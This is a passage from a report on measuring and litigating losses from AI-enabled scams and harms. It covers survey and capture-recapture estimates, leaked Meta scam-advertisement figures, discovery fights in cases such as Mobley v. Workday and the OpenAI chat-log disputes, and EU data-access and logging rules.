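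Surveys are worst at measuring the largest losses. The BJS estimate of about 36,000 investment fraud victims came from ten or fewer people in the sample. Investment fraud accounts for 41% of all the money lost in the FBI's 2025 data, so one more victim with a large loss in a survey's sample can considerably change its estimate of the national total.

An untrue answer distorts the estimate in the same way. In a survey of 1,000 adults in a country of 50 million, each respondent represents 50,000 people, so one invented loss of £100,000 adds £5 billion to the total. *Measuring What Matters*, from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA), describes its safeguards. GASA multiplies up from the mean loss per victim, so it first removes answers that contradict each other. It also removes losses larger than the household's annual income, unless the respondent reports going into debt or gives a convincing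 explanation. The rule is sensible, but it could exclude real victims who lost savings built up over decades. Mark, who lost a year's salary, would have been close to the limit.

Reporting rates from surveys also shouldn't be used to scale up dollar losses. In the BJS survey, 1.9% of victims said they had reported to IC3. Dividing the FBI's 2025 loss total by 1.9% gives $1.1 trillion, over five times the FTC's high estimate. The survey's typical victim lost little and had little reason to complain, while people who lost a lot are overrepresented in IC3's complaints. The survey also implied about 58,000 reports to IC3 in 2017, but IC3 received about 231,000 for comparable types of fraud.

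A survey can detect fraud that victims did not recognise by asking about their experiences without using the word "fraud". When BJS did this, only about a third of the people it classed as victims of medical billing fraud thought of themselves as victims. But this approach misses cases where the respondent still believes a cloned voice was real.

### Estimating from two lists that overlap

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method, capture-recapture, also works with lists of victims. *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (2025) applied it to Dutch companies that criminals had locked out of their computers between 2019 and 2022. It used police reports, the case files of a firm that helps victims recover, and leak sites, where attackers publish data stolen from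 companies that refuse to pay a ransom.

Among large companies, the police list held 48 attacks and the leak sites held 19. Ten attacks were on both. So the police knew about 10 of the 19 leaked attacks, or 53%. If they also knew about 53% of all attacks, then 48 is 53% of the total:

**total = 48 × 19 ÷ 10 ≈ 91**

The two lists together contain 57 different attacks (48 + 19 − 10), which leaves about 34 that neither recorded.

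The formula assumes independence, meaning that being on one list doesn't change a company's chance of being on the other. That is doubtful here because companies that refuse to pay end up on leak sites and may also be more willing to go to the police. If so, the overlap is larger than chance would produce and 91 is too low. If companies on one list were instead less likely to be on the other, 91 would be too high.

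A third list allows researchers to relax the assumption. Using all three lists, the researchers' preferred model estimated 81 unrecorded attacks on large companies, for a total of 138. When they also allowed the police list and the leak sites to depend on each other directly, the estimate of unrecorded attacks rose to 169. The usual statistical tests were split, with one slightly favouring each model. The researchers kept 81 because the second model gave unstable results for small companies, and leaving those companies out brought the estimate back to 81.

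They also concluded that their result agreed with a survey by Statistics Netherlands, but the agreement is loose. They put a large company's annual risk of attack at 1.3%, while the survey's figures were 4.0% for 2021 and 2.3% for 2022. One reason they give for the gap is that the survey may include failed attacks and companies hit indirectly through a supplier.

For AI scams, an estimator could use the overlap between banks' fraud claims and police complaints to estimate the number of victims, without any data from the platform. The lists would have to share enough details to match people, and a bank that tells its customers to file a police report would push the estimate down. Comparing IC3 with Sentinel would be worse, since some records are in both only because one database passes them to the other. The method also can't count people who had no chance of being on either list, such as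 those who never realized they had been scammed. The average loss per victim would have to come from another source.

### Test advertisements and donated data

None of these methods measures how many people saw a scam or how many responded. An outsider can find out on a small scale by placing an advertisement. The Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz did this in November 2025, in an account included in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. On a budget of about $300, he set up a flimsy cryptocurrency website and bought advertisements on Facebook and Instagram asking whether people wanted a 10% weekly return. The advertisements reached more than 20,000 users and brought well over 100 clicks and more than three dozen inquiries. Horwitz told those who inquired that he was a reporter and that such returns were too good to be true.

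About one viewer in 550 contacted Horwitz. In the leaked records of the Sapphire Network, a fraud operation that Qurium investigated, one in 14 people who registered deposited money. If Horwitz's inquirers had behaved the same way, one viewer in about 7,800 would have become a victim. For the hypothetical audience of ten million used earlier, that is about 1,300 victims. Applying the deposit rate to everyone who saw the advertisement would wrongly give over 700,000.

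The 1,300 could easily be several times too low or too high. Horwitz's advertisement used deliberately bland wording that his lawyers had cleared, and a deepfake of a trusted presenter would probably attract more people. On the other hand, sending a message is a smaller step than registering with a fake broker. Still, the calculation uses an observed response rate instead of a guess. Meta's software also offered Horwitz ten AI-generated versions of his advertisement. Running them alongside the original would have shown how much AI increased the response, but he declined because some made false claims.

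Researchers can instead open test accounts and record which advertisements appear. The main weakness of this method is that platforms personalise advertising. According to Meta's internal documents, users who click on scam advertisements are likely to see more of them, so a new account that never clicks will see fewer than the people most at risk. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking users to donate records of what their own accounts showed them. However, people who volunteer for research may be more careful online than the average victim, and a few thousand donors would include hardly anyone who had lost a large sum.

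### Meta's internal estimates

Leaked documents are the closest an outsider gets to the intermediary's own numbers. On November 6, 2025, Reuters reported that Meta had internally projected that 10.1% of its 2024 revenue, about $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Staff also estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day and that this category earned about $7 billion a year. Santa Clara County cites the 15 billion figure in its lawsuit. Staff estimated that there were another 22 billion scam attempts a day that involved no paid advertising, such as fake dating profiles.

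The 15 billion and the $7 billion come from separate documents. Fifteen billion showings a day is about 5.5 trillion a year, and dividing $7 billion by that gives roughly $1.28 per thousand showings. An advertising expert could compare this with market prices to check whether the two figures are consistent.

Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it included many legitimate advertisements. He said the company had later found that the true number was lower, but he declined to give it. He also said that the documents presented a selective view, and that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

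His objection is plausible, because staff made the estimate to plan spending on enforcement, where an overestimate does little harm. However, another document suggests that scams can fall outside Meta's rules. Police in Singapore sent the company 146 examples, and staff found that only 23% broke its policies. They wrote that the rest violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter", so a count limited to clear violations would have left those out.

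The $7 billion in revenue can be used to estimate the minimum that victims lost. Scammers would stop advertising if they took less from victims than they paid Meta, so victims worldwide probably lost at least $7 billion a year to these advertisements. If half of that revenue came from legitimate advertisers, the minimum would be $3.5 billion. This method needs no data on victims, but it can't give a maximum. The $16 billion is less useful because it includes revenue from advertisements for illegal gambling and banned medical products, and some of those buyers got what they paid for.

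Two other internal figures come closer to measuring losses. One analysis found that new rules in Europe and Britain making Meta liable for its users' scam losses could cost it up to $9.3 billion. In May 2025, safety staff estimated that Meta's platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the US. Taking a third of the FTC's range, which gives $10 billion to $65 billion, would not be a reliable way to estimate the losses from those scams. A third of scams may not account for a third of the money lost, and "involved" could mean anything from showing the first advertisement to carrying a few messages.

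The Ad Library may be a poor check on such figures because Meta's staff cleaned up the results of searches that Japanese regulators were likely to run. After a few months, the staff wrote that they had found fewer than 100 scam advertisements in a week, and none in the last four days. A prominent Japanese legislator praised the improvement. According to the articles that the Pulitzer Prizes republished, Meta then added the tactic to a "general global playbook" for countries including the United States, India and Brazil. Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called the cleanup "regulatory theater". Stone replied that fewer scam advertisements in the library means fewer on the platform.

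An outside researcher can test whether that holds beyond the cleaned-up searches by sampling the library with words that regulators are unlikely to have tried, such as ordinary phrases from victims' screenshots. The researcher can then compare the share of scams in those results with the share under celebrity names. Both samples would include only the advertisements still in the library. Meta holds the records of those it deleted and of how many people had already seen them.

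## Getting records preserved and produced in a lawsuit

Meta is unlikely to volunteer its records of deleted advertisements and the people who saw them, but a claimant who sues can ask a court to order Meta to release the records. Lawyers run this process, and the damages expert has to tell them early which records the calculation needs, because missing records can be hard to get later.

### Six steps and what to ask for at each

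These steps follow US federal procedure, and in practice they overlap.

1. The claimant's lawyer sends a preservation letter, which tells the company to stop deleting anything that bears on the dispute. The expert should ask for the retention settings, meaning how long the system keeps each kind of log and what triggers deletion. The letter should also ask the company to keep a working copy of the model version in use when the harm happened. Delay can cost the claimant the evidence. Cen and colleagues describe a Canadian visa case, *Mehrara v. Canada*, in which immigration officials deleted their working spreadsheets daily.
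2. After filing the suit, the lawyer sends written requests for documents and data. The expert should ask first for the schema, which lists the tables in a database, the fields in each table and what each field means. The lawyer can then request specific fields, such as the advertisement's number, the date and the count of views, instead of "all documents about scam advertisements".
3. The lawyer questions the company's technical witness under oath. The company has to choose someone who can speak for it on the topics the lawyer lists. Useful questions include which model version was live on which dates, whether "views" means people or showings, and which internal evaluations staff have already run and for whom.
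4. The two sides agree on a sampling protocol, which sets out who draws the sample, from which records and how. The expert should ask for the total number of records in each group, because nobody can scale up a sample without it. *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a job discrimination case, involved emails on backup tapes that were expensive to restore. The judge used a sample to find out how useful the emails were, then allowed the wider restoration and made the claimant pay part of the cost.
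5. The judge signs a protective order, which limits who may see the material and for what purpose. The expert needs permission to run their own code on the data and to state totals in open court. In the copyright case against OpenAI, the judge found that a protective order and de-identification together answered the company's privacy objection, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025).
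6. If the company still refuses, the lawyer files a motion to compel, which asks the judge to order production. The expert can help with a short statement of which factor in the loss depends on the missing record, and how wide the range of estimates is without it.

### Relevance and proportionality

A judge deciding a motion to compel asks whether the records are relevant and whether the request is proportionate. A record is relevant if it bears on a fact in dispute. To judge proportionality, federal courts consider the importance of the issues, the amount of money at stake, each side's access to the information, their resources, how much the evidence would help resolve the case, and whether the burden of producing it outweighs the benefit.

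A rough outside estimate helps show the amount at stake. Suppose a platform would have to spend $500,000 to extract three years of advertising records. That cost is out of proportion to a claim by one victim who lost $35,000. If 10,000 victims who lost $9,000 each sue together, the claim is worth $90 million and the cost is about 0.6% of it. The estimate doesn't need to be accurate, because even if the true loss were a tenth as large, the records would cost less than 6% of the claim.

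Each side's access to the information usually favours the claimant in AI cases, because the company has nearly all of it.

### The recurring objections

Cen and colleagues catalogued the arguments raised in disputes over access to automated systems. Eight are objections a company can raise. The replies in the table are ones a damages expert could make.

| Company's objection | Where it came up | Possible reply |
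|---|---|---|
| A general description of the method is enough | TrueAllele, a DNA program | A description contains no counts of people or payments |
| The developer's own tests are enough | TrueAllele; COMPAS, which scores defendants' risk of reoffending | Rerun the tests on people like the claimants |
| A person made the decision, or the AI played no part in this case | Canadian visas, State Farm, UnitedHealth | Ask how often staff departed from the software's suggestion |
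| The records are trade secrets | OpenAI, Meta | Totals reveal little about the system's design |
| The records would expose users | OpenAI | Replace names with random codes |
| Producing them is too difficult or expensive | OpenAI, Meta | Take a sample |
| Another format would do, or the claimant should pay | OpenAI, Meta | Accept if the format gives the same figure |
| The company had no duty to keep the records | OpenAI | Ask for retention settings and any summaries that staff made earlier |

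Their list also has two entries that read more like arguments for access, namely that many different systems could produce the same outputs and that outsiders lack the access they need to test performance.

Courts refused 21 times to open TrueAllele's source code, applying several different legal standards for admitting scientific evidence. The New Jersey court that ordered disclosure noted that the program's developer had written six of the seven published validation studies. The refusals matter less for damages than for proving fault, because estimating losses mostly requires counts and payments, which source code doesn't contain.

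The objection that a person made the decision is a bigger obstacle to estimating losses. In *Huskey v. State Farm*, two Black homeowners allege that the insurer examined Black customers' claims more strictly. State Farm admitted to using almost two dozen automated tools to route claims and flag possible fraud, but argued that employees handled each claim individually. Under *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), individual discretion of this kind isn't enough to support a class action. If State Farm wins that argument, each homeowner has to sue alone, and a request for every customer's records looks disproportionate.

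An expert can check such a claim against the logs. If staff followed the software's suggestion 98% of the time, they may simply have been approving its decisions, or they may have reached the same view independently. Comparing their decisions with those of staff who never saw the suggestion would help show which.

### A three-part test for judges

Some claimants need the records to justify asking for them. Cen and colleagues propose a test based on existing legal rules to help these claimants, but judges are free to ignore the test.

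The judge first compares the evidence each side holds. The request fails if the claimant could already prove the claim, or could not prove it even with all the company's evidence.

The judge then compares benefit with risk. The benefit is roughly what the claimant would have to spend to recreate the same access. The risk is what the company could lose by granting it, weighted by how likely the loss is. The request passes if its ratio of benefit to risk is at least as high as the ratio for a baseline, the minimum access needed to reproduce the elements of the legal claim:

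**benefit of request ÷ risk of request ≥ benefit of baseline ÷ risk of baseline**

Take a claim against a platform over scam advertisements, with invented figures. A leak of user data would cost the platform $20 million.

| Access | Benefit | Risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $1 million | $0.5 million | 2 |
| Every account's full log | $3 million | $2 million (10% chance of a leak) | 1.5 |
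| Views and clicks per advertisement, without accounts | $2 million | $0.4 million (2% chance) | 5 |

The request for full logs fails and the narrower one passes. In the last part of the test, the company may offer an alternative, such as supervised access or a different set of records, but it must let the claimant prove the same thing without lowering the ratio. A company determined to keep its records secret could instead accept an adverse inference, a finding that the missing evidence would have hurt its case.

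The test gives claimants a good reason to ask for less, and the authors think a request for de-identified logs could pass when the aim is to show how widely a model spread copied text. However, comparing ratios can rule out a worthwhile request. In the table, the benefit of the full logs exceeds their risk by $1 million, compared with $0.5 million for the baseline, yet the full logs fail. The company also knows the most about its own risk and has a strong incentive to overstate it. And some logs can't be recreated, so there is no dollar figure for their benefit.

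A few reproduced articles may be enough to establish a copyright claim, but they are little evidence of how many copies users received. A claimant's lawyer should therefore argue from the start that the size of the loss is part of what the claimant has to prove.

### Replacing one kind of access with another

Offering alternatives works because a party can sometimes use different records to answer the same question. For example, a publisher that wants to know whether a model learned its articles or merely predicted similar wording could test models released before and after an article appeared. If the developer has retired the older models, the publisher could search the training data for the article instead.

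In the *New York Times* case, the court appears to have decided on searches for the publishers' web addresses and for six-word sequences from their articles. OpenAI therefore doesn't have to hand over its whole training set, but the searches can miss paraphrases, very short excerpts and articles that another site republished. If damages depend on the number of works copied, each missed work lowers the total.

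Billing records can replace viewing records in a similar way. If a fraudster spent $60,000 at an average price of $6 per thousand showings, the platform showed the advertisements ten million times. If each viewer saw them four times on average, they reached 2.5 million people. The expert needs only these three numbers from the platform, not data on individual users, though the average of four may be wrong for people the platform targeted heavily.

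Access to the model is a poor substitute for logs. With enough computing power, an expert can estimate how often a chatbot writes a passage in response to a given prompt, but not how many people typed that prompt.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley sued Workday, a maker of hiring software, in 2023. The plaintiffs allege that its screening tools disadvantage Black, disabled and older applicants. The parties have argued over records for more than a year, which shows how hard it is to obtain evidence when a vendor and its customers each hold part of it.

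In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join an age discrimination claim against Workday as a group. Workday then had to identify the customers that used its AI features. On July 29, 2025, Judge Rita Lin ordered the company to include users of HiredScore, a product whose features Workday had deployed after the suit began, according to Livermore Vine (2025).

Her next order is a useful model for any case with a sensitive customer list. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Opt-In Plan* (2025) had applicants list the employers they had applied to through Workday since September 2020. A neutral administrator compared those names with Workday's list of customers that had used the AI features. Applicants could consent to employers releasing everything they held about the application. The parties were then to ask the employers whether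 the software had recommended each person. Workday's list was not final, and if it proved incomplete, Workday would pay to have the rejected applicants checked again.

Some evidence stays private because claimants' lawyers don't pursue it. In January 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) described evidence strongly suggesting that the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. They had received the customer list in October 2025 but had not subpoenaed any customers, and they appeared not to have downloaded entire volumes of documents for months. Judge Lin called it a close question whether they deserved more time, although Workday was also still producing documents.

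On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled on what Workday itself had to produce. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, describe the results:

- Workday could withhold its internal bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice.
- Workday did not have to produce its customers' applicant data, because it had no legal right to obtain that data on demand.
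- Workday had to produce the workforce reports it files with the government as an employer, because it uses the same tools to hire its own staff.

The ruling on bias tests is the most worrying for damages experts, who would normally ask for internal evaluations first. Facts aren't privileged merely because a client told them to a lawyer, and the claimants argued that test data is fact. Beeler disagreed because the choice of data could reveal the lawyers' thinking. Favro points out in *AI Governance* that a court in the OpenAI copyright case had refused to protect a spreadsheet of prompts and outputs, which it treated as a business document. Tests for ordinary product work are harder to shield, so an expert should ask who commissioned each evaluation, who received the results and whether engineers used them to change the product. The danger is that companies will route all their testing through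 lawyers, and Maatman and colleagues advise them to structure bias testing that way.

On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to reject the proposed class action and break up the group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claims. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is "no evidence" that its software scored most of them. It also says the claimants' expert did not analyse age, because the data produced in the case contains no ages. A request based on the schema could have revealed that gap much sooner.

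Workday also points out that the claimants' statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the software made no difference. People join a lawsuit like this because employers rejected or ignored them, so their statements would describe rejection in both groups even if the software had doubled the rejection rate. Comparing the groups properly requires data on all applicants, including those the employers hired. Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

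### Records held by someone outside the case

In *Mobley*, the defendant is the vendor, Workday, and its customers are not parties to the case. When the claimants eventually subpoenaed customers, some told them to ask Workday instead, while Workday said the data belonged to the customers. Judge Beeler encouraged the parties to work it out.

Workday's contract with its customers decided who controlled the data. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) explains that under Workday's standard agreement, the customer owns "all right, title and interest" in its content. Employers may therefore have to produce the data under subpoena. A claimant's lawyer should request the contract between vendor and customer at the start, and subpoena the customers without waiting for the vendor's answer.

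When a claimant sues an employer or insurer that bought a developer's software, the developer is the outsider, and courts protect outsiders more strongly against demands for evidence. Courts also limit requests from agencies. In June 2026 a federal court in Colorado declined to enforce two subpoenas from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that handles job discrimination complaints, for applicant data from Psychological Dimensions, a company that screened applicants for an employer. The court found no connection between the data and the complainant's experience or the decision against them. Culicover and DeGroff (2026) read the ruling as only a minor limit, since requests covering many applicants remain common in cases about screening at the hiring stage. An expert who wants every applicant's scores should explain how comparing them helps establish what happened to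 the complainant.

### One person's chat history

Families suing over a death usually need only one user's conversations, which raises few cost problems but serious privacy ones. Particle.news' *Estate Sues OpenAI and Microsoft, Alleging ChatGPT Fueled Murder-Suicide* reports that Suzanne Adams's estate says in its complaint that OpenAI cites a separate confidentiality agreement as its reason for withholding her son's complete chat history. The same summary mentions a report that OpenAI has no clear policy on users' data after they die.

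OpenAI used extracts from Adam Raine's chats in its defence but filed them under seal, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI says teen circumvented ChatGPT safeguards before suicide* (2025). An expert for the family should insist on the complete history, because a selection by either side can't support an estimate of how much the chatbot contributed.

The public's right to see such a history is a separate question from the claimant's. In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, which the province of British Columbia, survivors and victims' families brought against OpenAI, the company tried to keep all of the killer's conversations with ChatGPT sealed. Owen reports that Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on December 3, 2026, because OpenAI had not shown specific, compelling reasons that outweighed public access, and because press coverage had already made many of the conversations known.

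She rejected OpenAI's three legal arguments:

- The company cited the police investigation, but the police had not asked for the logs to stay secret.
- It referred vaguely to British Columbia's privacy law, but nobody there had asserted a privacy interest, and the province opposed sealing.
- It relied on the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts companies from disclosing the contents of users' electronic communications, but it failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

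The Stored Communications Act argument matters most for other claimants. Courts have generally found no exception in the Act for civil subpoenas, so if it covered chatbots, a provider could refuse to hand over conversations without the user's consent. Corley's ruling leaves OpenAI free to argue the point better later, and it doesn't bind other judges.

She ordered release on December 8, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. The claimants had also asked her to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, but she declined because ChatGPT's responses to a user who said she was a minor are central to the case.

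### Whether access changes the result

Few studies have tested whether claimants who get the records do better. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) covers 168 disputes over algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025, in 19 countries and seven fields, including hiring, credit and healthcare. Stewart coded how much evidence each claimant obtained and whether the claimant succeeded, defined as a settlement of at least $50,000, a court victory, an injunction or a regulator's finding against the company.

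| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Still open | Success rate in finished cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

Stewart acknowledges that the gap, though very large, doesn't show that access causes success. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, judges may grant access more readily in strong cases, and only 11 cases without access had finished. The coding adds to the problem because Stewart recorded partial access in borderline cases if the claimant could make specific, testable claims about the system, and such a claimant probably has a better case anyway. Stewart coded every case alone, and the paper's count of failed cases with access varies between seven and nine.

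Partial access did at least as well as full access, so claimants may not need everything. In *EEOC v. iTutorGroup*, for example, the agency obtained a $365,000 settlement after output data showed that hiring software was filtering out older applicants.

Stewart included six lawsuits against platforms to test whether access is enough. Stewart lists all six as having full access, and all failed. Stewart attributes this to Section 230, a US law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, though in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) the Supreme Court ruled on other grounds and did not address Section 230. The test is also weakened because judges dismissed all six cases on the complaint, before discovery, so the claimants never saw the platforms' internal records. The cases show that a legal rule can end a claim before anyone examines the evidence, but not what happens to claimants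 who have examined it.

The study also doesn't measure how much claimants recover. It counts a $50,000 settlement the same as a $50 million recovery, so it leaves open whether better records lead to more accurate awards.

### Arbitration

Stewart's sample probably leaves out confidential arbitrations. Many companies' terms of service require users to arbitrate disputes, often one at a time. Arbitrators usually allow less discovery than courts, and a request for platform-wide logs is hard to justify for a single user's loss. The result may also stay confidential, which makes it harder for an expert to combine evidence from many small claims.

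Lawyers can sometimes defeat an arbitration clause by showing that the user never properly agreed to it. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, tried to force arbitration in a suit over automatic subscription renewals. A federal judge refused because the notice of the terms on the sign-up page was not reasonably conspicuous, Bot Mutiny reports. An expert planning a group claim should ask early for the sign-up screens and the dates they changed, since users who joined under one version may be able to sue together while others can't.

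People harmed by someone else's use of a service often haven't agreed to the provider's terms. Adams's estate, for example, is suing over her son's conversations with ChatGPT, and a parent who pays a caller using a cloned voice usually has no contract with the company that made the cloning tool.

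## Data-access laws and rights to audit

Many victims never sue, and those who do can usually get only records relevant to their own dispute. Several laws require companies to keep or hand over records without a lawsuit. Legislators wrote most of these laws to help researchers study risks or regulators check safety, so the laws are not well suited to estimating losses.

| Law | Who may ask | For which records | How long the company must keep them | Use in computing compensation |
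|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40(4) | Approved non-commercial researchers, through a regulator | Internal data, including what individual users saw | No period | Through published results |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40(12) | Researchers, from the platform | Public posts | No period | Through published results |
| Digital Services Act, Article 39 | Anyone | Advertisements and how many people they reached | One year after the last showing | Yes, for the number exposed |
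| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Regulators | Event logs of high-risk systems | At least six months | Only if a court orders disclosure |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 15 | Any person, about themselves | Their personal data | No period | Yes, one person at a time |
| UK duty after a child's death | The regulator Ofcom, after a coroner contacts it | The child's use of the service | Normally one year | Only if the family later sues |
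| California employment rules | Claimants, through discovery | Data from automated hiring decisions | Four years | Yes |

Among these laws, only GDPR Article 15 gives victims a direct right to their own records. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a dental patient could get a free copy of his records without giving a reason, even though he wanted them for a claim against the dentist. An expert could ask hundreds of fraud victims to request their data and could then match it to their bank statements. This wouldn't give the total number of people exposed, because people who don't know they were victims won't ask. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies refuse requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data.

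### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's rulebook for online platforms, places its strictest duties on services that at least 10% of the EU population use each month. *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, explains that researchers can ask these services directly for public data, such as posts, or apply to a national regulator for internal data. Coimisiún na Meán decides most of these applications because most of the large platforms have their EU base in Ireland.

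*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), from the European Commission, sets the detailed rules for access to internal data. Researchers can request data on what individual users saw and clicked on, how advertisers targeted them, what a click cost, and the results of product tests. They can also request the prices and quantities of goods sold through a platform, so a researcher studying an online marketplace might see both what customers were shown and what they paid. Fraud victims on a social network, however, pay through their banks, which have no duty to researchers under the DSA.

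The conditions for data access suit academics better than damages experts. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, declare that they are independent of commercial interests relevant to the project, and promise to publish their results free of charge. An expert working for a claimant's law firm would struggle to declare that independence. The research must also concern systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content, or the measures platforms take against them. That covers scam advertisements but not an individual victim's losses. The regulation doesn't restrict who can cite the published results, so a claimant's expert could still take an exposure rate from an academic paper.

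The procedure can take nearly eight months, even without extensions. A regulator has 80 working days to decide on an application and can extend that. The platform then has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data or that sharing them would create a serious security or confidentiality risk, and the regulator has 15 days to respond. Mediation can add 65 working days. Matheson, an Irish law firm, notes that a platform may also be able to appeal under Irish broadcasting law. The regulation doesn't require the platform to keep the data during this process, and not having them is a valid objection.

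In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe one of the first applications, their team's request for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on October 28, 2025, the day the Commission's portal opened, and learned on February 19, 2026 that they had failed on five of seven points. They worked full time at universities but failed to prove that they were researchers because their documents were in the wrong language. They concluded that an application is a legal procedure with a very high burden of proof. They also asked whether the DSA suits forensic investigations that resemble contract research, a description that fits estimating damages.

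Regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A Commission official said the next day that no researcher had yet obtained access, according to *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). By September, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) described the campaign group AlgorithmWatch as already using its access to study Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. AlgorithmWatch had asked how many people still visit websites after a search. That number is close to a loss figure, because publishers could multiply the visits they lost by their advertising revenue per visit. But the request concerned media pluralism, and a total for all websites wouldn't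 show what any one publisher lost.

On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the DSA, and OpenAI's new duties start in January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU. It is unsettled whether researchers can also request data about ordinary conversations, the ones that matter in injury cases.

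### Why data about risk don't give a loss

Neither the DSA nor the 2025 regulation defines "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms use this gap to narrow the term to aggregated and anonymised datasets. These may be enough to study a risk, but estimating losses depends on linking records about the same person.

Suppose a platform reports that two million accounts saw a fraudulent advertisement in March, and banks report that 900 customers sent the fraudsters £4 million that month. Given only those totals, anywhere from none to all 900 of the payers could have seen the advertisement, and the loss connected with it could be anywhere from nothing to £4 million. If someone matches the two lists and finds that 600 payers saw it, an expert can add up what those 600 paid. Researchers can request individual records under Article 40(4), but they would still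 need the banks' cooperation and a legal basis for matching the names.

Article 39 is more immediately useful. It requires the largest platforms to publish an archive of their advertisements, including the number of people each one reached in the EU. Entries must stay up for a year after the advertisement was last shown. If a platform removes an advertisement as illegal or against its rules, it takes the content and the advertiser's name out of the archive but must still report the reach and the reason for removal. An expert could add up the EU reach of every advertisement removed for fraud. The total would count a person once for each of these advertisements they saw, and it would miss any scams the platform didn't catch.

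In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X, for failing to give researchers adequate access to public data and for breaches involving its advertising archive and paid blue ticks. None of that money goes to X's users. Article 54 entitles users to seek compensation for losses caused by a breach of the DSA, but Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, notes that courts have not yet clarified how far individuals can enforce the Act themselves. Even if they can, a user would have to show that the breach caused a loss, and it's hard to see how researchers' lack of access to data would have cost a fraud victim money.

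### What research tools leave out

Most researchers use the public-data route, which platforms serve mainly through research interfaces for searching and downloading posts. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, tested how complete two of these interfaces were. They ran one test account on Instagram during the 2024 US election campaign and one on TikTok before the 2025 German election, and saved every post the platforms recommended, more than 4,000 in total. Through the official interfaces, they could retrieve about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts. The interfaces also left out most of the accompanying information that platforms send to a user's browser, including what appear to be labels for AI-generated content.

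The Instagram result is partly out of date. About 49% of the posts came from accounts with fewer than 25,000 followers, which Meta excluded from full access for much of the study. Meta has since lowered the threshold to 100 followers, which would exclude only 2.5% of the same posts.

Deletion is a bigger problem for loss estimates. In Bekavac and Mayer's study, 18% to 23% of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, and 32% to 42% of the missing posts had already passed 100,000 plays. TikTok requires researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete any posts that are no longer available. Suppose a researcher finds 1,000 scam videos with 50 million views, and a month later TikTok removes 800 of them, with 40 million views. Anyone repeating the study would find 200 videos with 10 million views, although the victims lost just as much. Bekavac and Mayer used only one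 account on each of two platforms, and both accounts interacted mainly with political content, so the rates for fraud may be quite different. Estimates of fraud would probably still be too low, since platforms remove scams when they find them.

### Logs under the EU AI Act

Unlike Article 40, the EU AI Act requires companies to keep records. Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores people's credit, must be able to log events automatically. The provider that makes the system (Article 19) and the organisation that uses it (Article 26) must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period.

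Six months is a short time to keep logs that a claimant may need. The job applicants suing Workday have claims over applications dating back to September 2020, more than two years before the first lawsuit. If six months had been the only retention rule, the companies could have lawfully deleted most of the early logs by the time of that lawsuit. Dividing the duty to keep logs according to who controls them may also repeat a dispute from that case, in which Workday and its customers each told the claimants to ask the other.

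The logs might not contain what a damages expert needs. They are meant to help identify risks and monitor how a system works, and the Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. A hiring system that logs errors and version changes, but not each applicant's score, could arguably comply. Rejected applicants can't demand the logs as regulators can, although a missing log may help their claims under the EU's Product Liability Directive. Scam advertisements, voice cloning and general chatbots are mostly outside the high-risk category, so these articles don't require logs for them.

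The EU AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt until their makers change them significantly.

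### Britain and the United States

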